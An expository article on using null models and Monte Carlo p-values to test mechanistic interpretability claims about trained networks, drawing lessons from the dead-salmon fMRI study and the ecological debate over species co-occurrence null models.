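# Choosing null models for mechanistic claims about trained neural networks

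## What a null model is and what mechanistic claims assert

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations of trained neural networks, not just their inputs and outputs. Its findings are mechanistic claims: that a network contains a feature representing some concept, a circuit that performs some task, or a particular algorithm. A null model is a procedure for testing such a claim. It generates randomized data, networks or explanations that lack the claimed mechanism but keep other chosen structure. The researcher runs the same analysis on these as on the real network. If the results are equally good, the result on the real network is not evidence for the mechanism.

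### A dead fish and an untrained network

The best-known case of an analysis finding an effect where none could exist comes from brain imaging. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling. Functional MRI divides the brain into small cubes, or voxels, and the usual analysis tests each one separately for a change in signal while a photograph is on the screen. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the threshold of p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. About eight would be expected to pass by chance. Smoothing the images, a routine step, makes the signals in neighbouring voxels rise and fall together, so voxels that pass by chance tend to form clusters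 that look like brain regions.

No voxel remained significant after either of two standard corrections for multiple testing, even at a relaxed level of 0.25. One correction limits the chance of even a single false positive across all the tests (the family-wise error rate), and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the findings (the false discovery rate). In the journal article of the same title, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 studies from 2008 in the journal *NeuroImage*, about 74 per cent, had corrected for multiple testing.

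*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, an early transformer language model, with random weights in place of the trained ones. The experimenters fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, averaged each layer's activations over each sentence, and reduced them to principal components, the directions along which they vary most. They then correlated every component in every layer with the label "positive" or "negative". Some components correlated significantly with the label (p < 0.05), and a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations predicted the labels better than one would expect from a network that had learned nothing.

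The scattered components, like the salmon's voxels, come from running many tests without correcting for their number. The experimenters omitted the correction on purpose and do not expect these weak correlations to survive it. The classifier's success has a different cause. A random network still assigns each word its own vector, so an average over the sentence keeps some information about which words occurred in it, and words like "awful" and "wonderful" are good clues to a reviewer's opinion. The information is there, but it is a mistake to credit the network with having worked it out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classes this mistake as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made, which correcting for the number of tests does not fix. The hard cases are results that look large compared with chance but are typical of a randomized network.

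### The objects that claims are about

A transformer, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a block called an MLP transforms each token's vector. The heads and the MLP both add their output to a running sum that later layers take as input.

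A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property, such as sentiment or part of speech, from activations. In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) treat a probe's performance as evidence for or against the null hypothesis that the activations and the property are independent.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model trained to reconstruct activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers usually call these directions features and label each by the text on which it is most active. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature more strictly, requiring that its activation both predict the concept and be causally relevant to it. Under this definition, a direction that has only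 been labelled is still a candidate feature.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a task. Researchers usually check a circuit by measuring its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour when everything outside it is switched off. An interchange intervention is a more targeted test of whether part of an activation plays a hypothesized causal role. It runs the network on one input but replaces that part's value with the value it takes on another input.

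A toy network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how ablation and interchange interventions differ as checks on a circuit. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if either node is 1. If B is set to 0, the output still equals X, so the circuit consisting of A alone is perfectly faithful. Likewise, the circuit consisting of B alone is perfectly faithful when A is set to 0. An interchange intervention shows that both circuits are incomplete. If the network runs on X = 0 but A is given the value it has when X = 1, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with B alone predicts 0. The same swap on B rules out the circuit with A alone. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts the correct output under every intervention.

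### Four claims that are easy to run together

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between information that a network represents and information that it uses. It also distinguishes between showing that a component matters and showing what it does. The untrained BERT shows that information can be present without training having put it there, so the origin of the information is a separate question. Together, these distinctions give four claims. For example, suppose a researcher has found sentiment in the sixth layer of a model trained to label film reviews as positive or negative.

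| The claim | What holds if it is false | A null model that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment is present in the layer | Activations and labels are unrelated | Shuffle the labels among the reviews and retrain the probe |
| Training put it there | An untrained network carries it just as well | Keep the architecture, draw new random weights |
| The model uses it | Removing it disturbs the output no more than removing something comparable | Remove random directions of the same size, or other features that are equally active |
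| The model computes it by a named algorithm: add up word scores and flip the sign after "not" | The model reaches the same labels by another route | Run the same search for the algorithm on networks that do not implement it |

Each row can be true while the next is false. The claim of presence is true of the random BERT, but the claim about training is false. A trained model might represent sentiment cleanly but not use it, because enough reviewers write a score like "9/10" in the text that the model can predict the label from the score. Or it might use sentiment but have memorized "not good" and "not bad" as fixed phrases, with no step that flips a sign. Comparing against shuffled labels would detect none of these failures, because shuffling only tests whether the activations are related to the labels, and in all of these networks they are.

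The gap between presence and use can be wide in practice. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) trained SAEs on two layers each of two small open language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. It labelled each feature with the next token most over-represented where the feature was active, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common there as usual. To check this rule, it built 16 fakes, including random directions, scrambled features and noisy copies of real ones, and all 16 failed. It then took the 150 features with the strongest labels from each layer, subtracted each feature's contribution from the network, and tested whether this worsened predictions of the labelled token more than predictions elsewhere, by at least 1.96 standard errors. Of the 405 features that could be paired with a control of matched activity, 45 per cent passed, compared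 with 0.5 per cent of the controls. The features' pass rate ranged from 24 to 58 per cent across layers.

The labels carried real information about use, but more than half of them still lacked causal support, even though they had passed every comparison with the null models. This result has two limitations. First, the null models were easy to beat, since even the noisy copies kept little of the original's over-representation. Second, removal can miss a feature that the network does use. In the toy network, setting A to 0 while X = 1 changes nothing, because B still carries the value. Failing the removal test therefore leaves a feature's role unproven but doesn't refute it.

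Moving from a claim about use to a claim about the algorithm is harder still. Hu and colleagues describe a brain region in zebra finches where sudden silencing disrupts song at once but permanent destruction causes only a temporary deficit, because sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits downstream. The effect of an intervention therefore reflects both what the part does and how the rest of the system reacts. *Position* (2026), a review of causal language in the field, describes how papers repeatedly report faithfulness or similar scores in support of causal claims without stating the assumptions that would connect the two.

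### The test, step by step

Whatever the claim, the arithmetic is the same.

1. Choose a test statistic, a single number such as probe accuracy or circuit faithfulness, and compute it on the real network.
2. Choose a null model and draw B randomized cases from it.
3. Run the whole analysis afresh on each case, including any training or searching. The resulting B values form the null distribution.
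4. Count the null values that are at least as large as the observed one. Call this count b.
5. Compute the Monte Carlo p-value, p = (1 + b) / (B + 1), and reject the null if p is at or below a threshold fixed in advance, usually 0.05.

With B = 20 randomized networks, a real network that beats all of them gets p = 1/21, or 0.048, just below the 0.05 threshold. If one randomized network matches it, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095, and the result is no longer significant. With B = 100, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or 0.0099. The result stays significant if up to four randomized networks match the real one (5/101, or 0.0495), but a fifth raises p to 0.059.

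The added 1 counts the real case itself. If the null is true, the observed value is one more draw from the null distribution, so it is equally likely to hold any rank among the B + 1 values, and the chance that it is in the top k is k/(B + 1). This requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the real case with a randomized one leaves the joint distribution unchanged when the null is true. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* also describes the p-value as a rank, and notes that 19, 99 or 999 replicates make the 5 per cent level exact.

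Leaving out the 1 is tempting, because b/B is an unbiased estimate of the probability that a null value reaches the observed one. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show why it fails. Call that unknown probability q. When the null is true and the statistic is continuous, q is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For a given q, the count b follows a binomial distribution, and averaging over all values of q gives

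P(b = k) = ∫₀¹ C(B, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ᴮ⁻ᵏ dq = 1/(B + 1)

for every k from 0 to B. A researcher who rejects whenever b/B is at most α therefore raises a false alarm with probability (⌊αB⌋ + 1)/(B + 1), where ⌊αB⌋ is αB rounded down. At α = 0.05 and B = 20 that comes to 2/21, or 9.5 per cent, nearly double the advertised rate. At B = 100 it is 5.9 per cent.

The problem gets worse as the number of tests grows. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 of them will get b = 0 and hence an estimated p-value of exactly zero, which no later correction can raise. An SAE dictionary with tens of thousands of features has the same problem. The correct formula avoids the zeros, but large searches then need many more random networks. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a researcher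 who probes all twelve layers of BERT needs p ≤ 0.0042, which requires 239 random networks. For 10,000 SAE features, the number is 199,999. Maleki and colleagues list multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons among the contributions statisticians could still make to the field.

### Two ways to be wrong

A Type I error, or false positive, is rejecting the null when the claimed mechanism is absent. A Type II error, or false negative, is failing to reject the null when the mechanism is present. Power is the probability that a test detects a mechanism that is present, which is one minus the Type II error rate. Reducing the rate of one error usually raises the rate of the other. Bennett and colleagues warn that the Bonferroni correction is too strict for most brain scans, because neighbouring voxels are far from independent, and that it discards valid results. Their scan of a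 dead salmon could not have shown this, because a dead fish has no brain activity for a test to miss. Like an untrained network, it can expose only Type I errors.

The p-value formula controls false positives relative to the null the researcher built. Whether it controls them for the claim depends on what that null preserves. Suppose the claim is that the first six layers of the review model combine words into a judgement of the whole sentence, so that "not bad" counts as praise, and the statistic is probe accuracy at layer six. Suppose also that networks with fully random weights score about 70 per cent, give or take 2, and that trained word embeddings (the vectors the network starts with) alone are enough to reach 80 per cent, because training places "superb" near "excellent".

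If the layers do no combining, the real network still scores 80 and beats every random network. The test therefore rejects almost every time, and the Type I error rate for this claim is close to 100 per cent instead of 5. Raising B from 100 to 10,000 only makes the wrong result look more certain. The null removed the trained embeddings along with the mechanism, and the embeddings produced the difference. A null that keeps the trained embeddings and randomizes the layers above them would also score near 80, provided the random layers pass the information along, and the error rate would fall to about 5 per cent.

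Now suppose that the layers do combine words, and that this raises accuracy to 85. A cautious researcher creates null networks by keeping the embeddings and the first six layers as trained and randomizing only the later layers. Every null network then has the same layer-six activations as the trained network, so each null value equals the observed one, b equals B, and p is exactly 1. The test has no power to detect the mechanism because the null networks retain it. Real cases are usually less extreme. For instance, a checkpoint saved late in training may contain a partly formed version of the mechanism, and using it as a null would reduce the test's power without eliminating it. Ecologists have debated the same trade-off since the 1970s, when the question was how much of a real group of islands a randomized one should preserve.

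## The dispute over island birds and what a null should preserve

Ecologists record which species live on which islands in a presence-absence matrix, with a row for each species and a column for each island. A cell holds 1 if the species lives on the island and 0 if it does not. A row total is the number of islands a species occupies, and a column total is the number of species on an island, or its richness. Ecologists disagreed over whether the pattern of 1s in such a matrix can show that species compete, and much of the dispute was about whether a null model should keep those totals.

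### Diamond's checkerboards

Jared Diamond's "The assembly of species communities" (1975) summarized more than a decade of fieldwork on the birds of New Guinea and the nearby Bismarck Archipelago. Gotelli's *How Do Communities Come Together?* (1999) describes one of its findings, that some pairs of fruit-eating pigeon species never shared an island. Diamond called this a checkerboard distribution and attributed it to competition for limited resources.

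The inference assumes that species settling independently of each other would have shared at least some islands. Whether they would depends on how widespread they are. Suppose there are eight islands, and A and B each live on four. Only one of the 70 ways to choose B's four islands avoids all of A's, so the probability of a checkerboard is 1/70, or 1.4 per cent. If each species lives on a single island, the probability is 7/8. An archipelago with many rare species will therefore contain many checkerboards even if none of its birds compete. Having more species also creates more chances to find a checkerboard, since 60 species make 1,770 pairs.

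### Holding the totals fixed

Connor and Simberloff (1979), in *The Assembly of Species Communities*, tried to show what communities would look like without competition. They used a computer to reassign species to islands at random, while keeping the number of islands each species occupied and the number of species on each island (the row and column totals) at their observed values. They also restricted each species to islands within the range of richness where it actually occurred. Diamond had never published the full Bismarck records, so they used other faunas, including the birds of the New Hebrides (now Vanuatu). Many of the patterns that Diamond's rules predicted also appeared in the randomized communities, where no species influenced another. Gotelli notes that plant ecologists had used null models as early as the 1920s, but credits this paper with making them popular.

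The simplest change that preserves both totals is a swap. If species A lives on island 1 but not island 2, and species B lives on island 2 but not island 1, the swap moves A to island 2 and B to island 1, as the arrows below show.

| Species | Island 1 | Island 2 | Island 3 | Island 4 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
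| Column total | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Before the swap, A shares no island with B or C, so the matrix contains two checkerboard pairs. After the swap, A and C share island 2, leaving A and B as the only checkerboard pair. The swap doesn't change any row or column total.

This example is small enough to list all fifteen matrices with these row and column totals. Three contain two checkerboard pairs, and the other twelve contain one. If all fifteen are equally likely, a matrix with two pairs has p = 3/15, or 0.2, which is no reason to reject chance.

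Real matrices have too many alternatives to list, so ecologists sample them, for instance by making thousands of swaps. Gotelli and Ulrich (2012), in *Statistical challenges in null model analysis*, name three reasonable algorithms that keep both totals, and warn that not all of them sample truly at random from the full set. The example shows how a bias can arise. A matrix with two checkerboard pairs offers eight possible swaps, while a matrix with one pair offers six. A program that makes a randomly chosen swap at every step will therefore spend 25 per cent of its steps on matrices with two pairs, when the correct share is 20 per cent. To remove this bias, the program can pick two species and two islands at random at each step, and count the current matrix again whenever no swap is possible there.

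### Is competition already in the totals?

Diamond and Michael Gilpin replied in 1982. They re-examined Connor and Simberloff's analysis and reached the opposite conclusion: three of the faunas were far from random, and the test did not work on the fourth. One of their objections was that Connor and Simberloff had diluted the effect of competition by testing whole faunas, when competition should occur mainly among ecologically similar species, such as pigeons that eat the same fruit. If ten of 60 species are fruit-eating pigeons, pairs of these pigeons make up 45 of the 1,770 possible pairs, or 2.5 per cent. Even if no two of them ever shared an island, an average over every pair would barely change.

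Dilution is a fault of the test statistic, and ecologists can fix it without changing the null model. They can test each pair separately if they correct for the 1,770 tests. Gotelli and Ulrich suggest testing the whole matrix first and then the pairs, with adjusted p-values.

Diamond and Gilpin's other main objection was to the totals themselves. The argument has four steps:

1. Competition can keep a species off islands where it could otherwise live, and it can limit how many species an island supports. It therefore affects row and column totals.
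2. The null model copies both totals from the real matrix.
3. Every randomized matrix therefore contains part of the effect of competition.
4. The test measures only how the real matrix differs from the randomized ones, so it underestimates competition and may miss it altogether.

In the eight-island example, species A lives on four islands and species B on the other four, so every column total is 1. Any matrix with those totals has one species on each island, so every randomized matrix is a perfect checkerboard and p = 1. A null model that keeps only the row totals gives p = 1/70. If each island has one pigeon species because the two exclude each other, the column totals reflect that exclusion, and a null model that keeps them has no power to detect it. Diamond and Gilpin likewise objected that the method could not detect a checkerboard, the most extreme pattern that competition can produce.

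Drawing null communities from a pool of species that competition has already shaped leads researchers to underestimate competition. Colwell and Winkler (1984) named this problem the Narcissus effect in *A null model for null models in biogeography*. They also described the J. P. Morgan effect, in which competition becomes harder to detect as the null model draws species from a wider taxonomic range.

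Connor and Simberloff defended their null model on grounds of parsimony, arguing that if a random process without competition reproduces a pattern, the pattern gives no reason to invoke competition. They did not conclude that chance had assembled the birds, because failing to reject a null hypothesis does not establish any theory. With this defence they largely concede the fourth step. The test may well miss competition, but those who assert competition must find a pattern that the totals cannot explain. Such a pattern would still not establish competition, as Connor and Simberloff recognized, because different causes can produce the same associations between species. Weiher (1998) regrets the common belief that null models test for competition, when they test whether species occur independently of one another. Two pigeon species that prefer different forests could form a checkerboard without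 ever competing.

Competition can affect the totals, as the first step of the argument says, but so can an island's area, its habitats and how well each species crosses water. A null model that ignores the totals treats all species as equally common and all islands as equally suitable, so real matrices will differ from it for reasons unrelated to competition. The ecologist J. Bastow Wilson later named this the Jack Horner effect, in which a test rejects the null because of some pattern other than the one in the hypothesis. The film-review network is an example, since it beat fully random networks only because of its trained word embeddings.

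Research on nestedness, a pattern in which the species on poorer islands are a subset of those on richer ones, shows how much the totals matter. Atmar and Patterson (1993) attributed the pattern to species dying out in a regular order, and tested it against a null model that scattered species over islands without constraint. Gotelli and Ulrich report that most real matrices are significantly nested against that null model, but only about 10 per cent are when the null model keeps both totals. They infer that differences between species and between sites may produce much of the apparent nestedness. But the smuggling argument applies here too, because extinctions in a regular order would themselves leave some species rare and some islands poor. The gap between the two figures is therefore not simply a count of false positives.

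Simulation can show whether the totals completely hide the effect of competition, as they do in the eight-island case. Ulrich, Jabot and Gotelli (2017) started from a neutral model, in which individuals of every species have the same chances of birth and death, and let competition alter those chances in a uniform environment. Common null models and statistics still detected non-random patterns, both when the species formed a strict competitive ranking and when, as in rock-paper-scissors, no species beat all the others. The fourth step is therefore too strong if it means that null models generally cannot detect competition, though they may still underestimate it.

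### What ecologists agreed on

The controversy ran through the early 1980s. Harvey, Colwell and colleagues (1983) reviewed the subject in *Null Models in Ecology* a year before Colwell and Winkler published their criticisms. Tempers later cooled, but in 1999 Gotelli still described the controversy as "by no means over". His example was a newer proposal that competition spreads species evenly across functional groups. Three teams tested it on desert rodents and disagreed about its importance. They all had the same data, which had not been possible with the Bismarck birds, but their null models made different assumptions.

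Gotelli and Ulrich reported in 2012 that the general controversy had died down, but that many disputes about building and interpreting null models remained. They prefer to guard against false positives, even when this reduces statistical power, both because of the appeal to parsimony that had motivated Connor and Simberloff and because biogeographic data are almost always observational, and inference without controlled experiments calls for caution. Presley and colleagues, by contrast, had recommended in 2010 letting both totals vary so that they cannot conceal the effect. Gotelli and Ulrich reply that this unconstrained null model has performed poorly and risks finding significant patterns too often.

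Agreeing on a null model would not have settled every case, because the result also depends on the statistic. Gotelli and Ulrich give an example matrix of ten species and six sites. By one popular measure of nestedness it is significantly nested, by another it is significantly the reverse, and by a third it is neither. The measures still disagree whether the null model preserves both the species and site totals or neither.

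Ecologists still use the smuggling argument. *The tangled link between β- and γ-diversity* (2016) argues that a Narcissus effect weakens the conclusions of studies on how much species composition varies from place to place within a region. A larger regional pool of species can be expected to increase that variation by itself, so researchers use null models to look for variation beyond what the pool explains. Ecologists now accept null models as useful but have not agreed on what they should preserve.

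### Which structure is not in question

McClain (2007) quotes Colwell and Winkler, who say the null hypothesis in such tests is that real patterns match "patterns generated by a particular model of the world", not that they match random ones. McClain's own subject, the number of species at different points in a region, illustrates this. If each species' range is a random stretch between two coastlines, ranges overlap most in the middle, so the number of species peaks there without any ecological cause. Under other assumptions the null pattern is flat. Both models are random, but whether a peak in the middle needs explaining depends on which one is used as the null.

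Choosing a null model therefore means choosing which structure to take as given. Gotelli compares Connor and Simberloff's approach to the Hardy-Weinberg equilibrium in population genetics, where this choice is explicit. Suppose a gene has two variants, with frequencies 0.6 and 0.4. If the variants pair up at random, 36 per cent of individuals have two copies of the more common variant (0.6²), 48 per cent have one of each (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) and 16 per cent have two copies of the less common one (0.4²). Past selection may explain why the more common variant reached 0.6, but the test takes that frequency as given and can show only whether the variants pair up non-randomly.

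A null model that preserves how many islands each species occupies and how many species each island has can test whether two pigeon species share fewer islands than those totals would explain. It can't test whether competition determines how many species an island can hold, because it keeps that number fixed.

The smuggling argument applies to neural networks whenever a null model preserves something that training has changed. Suppose a researcher shuffles the weights within each layer. This preserves the sizes of the weights, much as Connor and Simberloff preserved the totals, but training changes sizes as well as arrangement. If the claimed mechanism depends on a few very large weights, every shuffled network has them too, and the comparison measures only the effect of their arrangement. Drawing new random weights avoids that problem but risks the Jack Horner effect, because the trained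 network may differ from the null merely by having larger weights.

The statistic must also be able to vary under the null model. Gotelli and Ulrich cite a test of species independence that compares the variance in island richness with the summed variances of the individual species. Both quantities depend only on the row and column totals, so the result is identical for every matrix that keeps those totals. Similarly, shuffling a layer's weights doesn't change their average size, so that average would be useless as a statistic under a null model that shuffles the layer.

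The analogy fails where experiments are possible. Ecologists cannot rerun the history of the Bismarck Archipelago without competition to find out what the totals would have been, but a researcher with a small network can save its weights before training and measure how their sizes change. They can also train it again from other random starting points, or on film reviews that contain no negation, and see whether similar sizes appear without any step that handles "not". This makes the first step of the smuggling argument measurable. The researcher can also rescale the trained weights to their original sizes and check whether the mechanism still works.

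These experiments also weaken one of Gotelli and Ulrich's reasons for favouring strict null models, the lack of controlled experiments in ecology. If a trained network differs from a loose null model but not from a strict one, a researcher can investigate by experiment whether the extra structure in the strict model is part of the mechanism, whereas an ecologist with only a presence-absence matrix has to rely on argument.

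Researchers who retrain a network must still choose what to preserve. A network trained on reviews without negation has also seen fewer sentences, or different ones, and may differ from the original in ways unrelated to "not". Most researchers can't afford to retrain the largest models, and many developers release a model's weights without its training data. Researchers can still intervene on those models, but they are little more able than Diamond's critics were to observe what the same history would have produced without the mechanism.

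## How ecologists measured false positives and false negatives

For twenty years ecologists argued about the totals from principle and from data on real archipelagos, where nobody knew the right answer. Gotelli (2000), in *Null Model Analysis of Species Co-occurrence Patterns*, built artificial matrices for which the answer was known, then counted false positives on matrices that a computer had filled at random and false negatives on matrices with a built-in pattern.

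### Nine null models and four statistics

A null model can hold the row totals fixed, so that each species keeps its observed number of islands. It can make them proportional, so that common species tend to stay common but the numbers vary. Or it can ignore them, so that all species are equally likely to fill a cell. The column totals allow the same three choices, which gives nine null models. Connor and Simberloff's model holds both sets of totals fixed, while the loosest model places the occurrences at random across the whole matrix.

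Gotelli crossed these with four statistics. Three are the number of perfect checkerboard pairs, the number of different species combinations found on the islands, and a variance ratio that depends only on the totals. The fourth is the checkerboard score, or C score, which Stone and Roberts introduced in 1990. If species i lives on Sᵢ islands, species k lives on Sₖ, and they share Q of them, the pair scores

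(Sᵢ − Q)(Sₖ − Q)

and the C score is the average over all pairs of species. The first factor counts the islands that have i but not k, and the second counts those that have k but not i. Their product is the number of ways to pick one island of each kind. Each pick is a two-by-two checkerboard of the sort that a swap reverses.

In Gotelli's small example of five species at six sites, species A lives at sites 1, 2 and 4, and species C at sites 5 and 6. They share no sites, so the pair scores 3 × 2 = 6. Species E lives at sites 1, 2 and 3 and shares two of them with A, so A and E score only 1 × 1 = 1. The scores of all ten pairs add up to 17, so the C score of the matrix, which is their average, is 1.7. If someone then finds species C at site 4 as well, A and C are no longer a perfect checkerboard. A count of perfect checkerboards would then exclude the pair, while their C score would only fall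 from 6 to (3 − 1)(3 − 1) = 4.

### False positives on random matrices

Gotelli generated random matrices in four ways from a real matrix, which records 55 occurrences of 17 finch species on 19 West Indian islands. The first method scattered the 55 occurrences at random over all 323 cells. The other three kept the number of islands each species occupied but chose the islands at random. One made every island equally likely, another weighted islands by their number of finch species, and the last weighted them by the logarithm of their area. Each method produced 100 matrices, and each test compared every matrix with 1,000 randomizations. A test rejected the null if p was below 0.05 in either tail, so a sound test would reject it about 10 per cent of the time.

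The table gives the share of random matrices that each null model rejected, averaged over the recipes and the statistics.

| | Columns equally likely | Columns proportional | Columns fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rows equally likely** | 49% | 43% | 70% |
| **Rows proportional** | 43% | 40% | 57% |
| **Rows fixed** | 6% | 14% | 6% |

The false positive rate depends mainly on whether the null model fixes the row totals. Fixing the column totals makes much less difference, and fixing them alone gives the highest rate. The two figures of 6 per cent are below 10 mainly because tests using the count of species combinations almost never rejected the null. With the C score alone, the rate was 10 per cent with both totals fixed and 8 per cent with only the row totals fixed. The null with fixed rows and proportional columns rejected 27 per cent of the random matrices with the C score, though its combined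 figure of 14 per cent looks tolerable.

### The noise test

To measure power, Gotelli needed matrices with a real pattern. Diamond and Gilpin had published one in 1982 as an example of what any decent test should detect. It had 20 species on 20 islands, and 100 of the 190 species pairs formed perfect checkerboards. Nearly every combination of null model and statistic detected the pattern at p < 0.001, so the matrix could not separate good tests from bad ones.

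Gotelli therefore scrambled the matrix gradually, swapping the contents of two random cells in every row each round, up to 20 swaps per row. Gotelli ran five such sequences and plotted the average p-value against the amount of noise. A test with low power loses significance after the first few swaps, when most of the pattern remains, while a test prone to false positives still gives a significant result when the pattern is gone. The ideal test's p-value stays below 0.05 until about half the matrix is scrambled, then rises well above it.

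The counts of perfect checkerboards and species combinations lost significance quickly, since a single misplaced occurrence can destroy a checkerboard. The C score with both totals fixed performed best, staying significant until about half the cells had moved.

Gotelli took this as an answer to the smuggling argument, because the test still found the pattern with the totals fixed, but it is only a partial answer. Each exchange took place within a row, so the row totals never changed, and the pattern was always in the arrangement of the species. The noise test therefore could not show whether the null model misses competition that has made some species rare.

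Lavender, Schamp and Lamb (2016), in *The Influence of Matrix Size on Statistical Properties of Co-Occurrence*, also point out that Diamond and Gilpin's matrix is biologically unrealistic. They generated more plausible matrices, reshuffled each one within its rows 10,000 times, and kept the version with the highest C score. When the null model fixed both row and column totals, the test detected the pattern in at least 95 per cent of matrices with fewer than 13 sites, but in only half of those with 50 sites. The smuggling argument may explain some of this loss of power. Reshuffling within rows changes the column totals, and species share fewer sites when they are spread evenly over them. Some of the pattern may therefore have been in the column totals, which the null model preserved.

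### One set of finches, opposite verdicts

The real finch matrix has a C score of 3.79 and 91 perfect checkerboard pairs. The null model determines whether either number is evidence that the finches avoid each other. The p-values below come from one-tailed tests for more separation than the null model predicts.

| Null model | Expected C score | p | Expected checkerboard pairs | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
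| Neither total fixed | 7.21 | 1.000 | 71.23 | 0.001 |
| Row totals fixed | 2.93 | < 0.001 | 94.86 | 0.873 |
| Both totals fixed | 2.75 | < 0.001 | 89.30 | 0.239 |

The C score gives no sign of separation under the fully random null, but a strong one when row and column totals are both fixed. The checkerboard count gives the opposite result under each null.

The row totals explain the reversal. Ten of the 17 finch species live on a single island, while one lives on 17. The fully random null spreads the 55 occurrences evenly, so a typical species lives on about three islands. Two species with three islands each can score up to 9, but two single-island species can score at most 1, so evening out the totals raises the expected C score. It also lowers the expected number of checkerboards, because rare species often share no islands by chance and the null has fewer rare species. Neither change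 depends on whether any finches avoid each other. This is the Jack Horner effect again, and here it produces a false negative with the C score and probably a false positive with the checkerboard count.

Ferkingstad, Holden and Sandve (2013), in *Monte Carlo null models in ecology*, repeated the C score test with 10,000 randomizations of each kind. Every fully random matrix scored above the real one, and every matrix with both totals fixed scored below it. They prefer to fix only the row totals, because the islands' totals look typical of what that null model produces and because fixing both allows very little rearrangement. Their preferred null model gave p = 0.0004, a slightly weaker result than fixing both totals gave. A null model that preserves more structure is therefore not always harder to reject, because its scores can have a narrower spread, which makes the same observed value look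 more extreme.

Gotelli recommends the C score with row and column totals fixed as a first analysis for lists of species on islands, but not for every kind of data. In a survey of ants in Virginia, 25 identical traps stood in one small field, and 13 caught nothing. There is little reason to think that the empty traps were in bad places for ants. One null model made each trap's chance of receiving ants proportional to its catch, so it never put an ant in an empty trap. The C score was significant against this model (p = 0.007), but not against one that fixed row totals and made all traps equally likely (p = 0.682).

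A significant C score also does not establish what kind of pattern the matrix contains. In *Pattern detection in null model analysis* (2013), Ulrich and Gotelli found that the same matrix can be classified as segregated, aggregated and nested at once under a single null model. They concluded that this casts doubt on earlier findings, based on the C score, of segregation across whole matrices.

### What counted as random

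The false-positive rates depend on the recipes for random matrices. Three of the four recipes were themselves null models under test: the fully random null, the null that fixes the rows and treats all columns alike, and the null with fixed rows and proportional columns. Any null model should reject about 10 per cent of the matrices it generated itself.

With the C score, the fully random null rejected an average of 76 per cent of the test matrices. If it rejected 10 per cent of those made with its own recipe, the first of the four, it must have rejected (4 × 76 − 10)/3, or 98 per cent, of the rest. Had Gotelli used only the first recipe, this null would have raised few false alarms. It did badly because the other three recipes kept the finches' very unequal row totals. The benchmark therefore shows that a null model that ignores differences in how common species are will nearly always raise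 a false alarm when those differences have causes other than competition. It can't show that competition played no part in the finches' differences.

The null that fixes both row and column totals is easier to defend. It generated none of the test matrices, and it passed because the first two recipes make all matrices with the same totals equally likely, exactly as this null assumes, and the other two come close. It should do well wherever species settle independently in roughly the way these recipes describe.

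Some processes without competition can still produce too many false positives. Ulrich and Gotelli (2007), in *Disentangling community patterns of nestedness and species co-occurrence*, simulated two sets of 400 matrices without competition. For the first set, they drew individuals at random from a large community with a few abundant species and many rare ones, until each site had its quota of species. The C score with row and column totals fixed classed 44 of these matrices (11 per cent) as segregated, when chance would give 2.5 per cent. For the second set, they placed occurrences with equal probability, and the same test classed only 7 as segregated. They advise care with the C score when a matrix has more than 2,500 cells or is more than half full.

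Molina and Stone (2020), in *Difficulties in benchmarking ecological null models*, reject this way of choosing a null model. They mainly criticize a larger benchmark by Ulrich and Gotelli (2010), which paired 14 null models with six statistics and used a fifteenth procedure to generate the random matrices. They argue that this is circular. If the fifteenth procedure is the best description of a community without competition, ecologists should use it as their null model and ignore the other 14. If nobody knows whether it is the best, it should be tested with the others, and it will score best, because its rejection rate on its own matrices is exactly the benchmark's target.

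Molina and Stone also object to the term "Type I error". By the textbook definition, a test makes a Type I error when it rejects a null model that generated the data, and the researcher sets that rate in advance. When the matrices come from a different procedure, rejecting the null is correct, so the benchmarks measured power. They add that choosing tests with a low rejection rate therefore favors low power, and that a test that misses one difference may miss others that matter.

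This objection is correct under the textbook definition, but ecologists also need the error rate for the claim about competition. If a test rejects the fully random null only because some finches are rare, the rejection doesn't support that claim, and Gotelli's percentages estimate how often this happens in the communities the recipes describe. Molina and Stone allow for this under the term "robustness", meaning how well a test keeps its error rate when the null model's side assumptions fail but the hypothesis of interest still holds. They object that the benchmarks changed everything at once. A proper robustness test changes one assumption at a time, by a controlled amount.

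They propose choosing the null model from knowledge of the particular system. A researcher should fix the column totals, for example, only if there is an ecological reason why some sites hold more species. With an explicit model of competition's effects, the researcher can also choose the statistic with the most power to detect them. Finally, the researcher should test robustness, for example by letting the row totals vary by increasing amounts, as they would through counting errors, and noting when the error rate starts to rise. They offer no ranking of null models and doubt that a general one exists.

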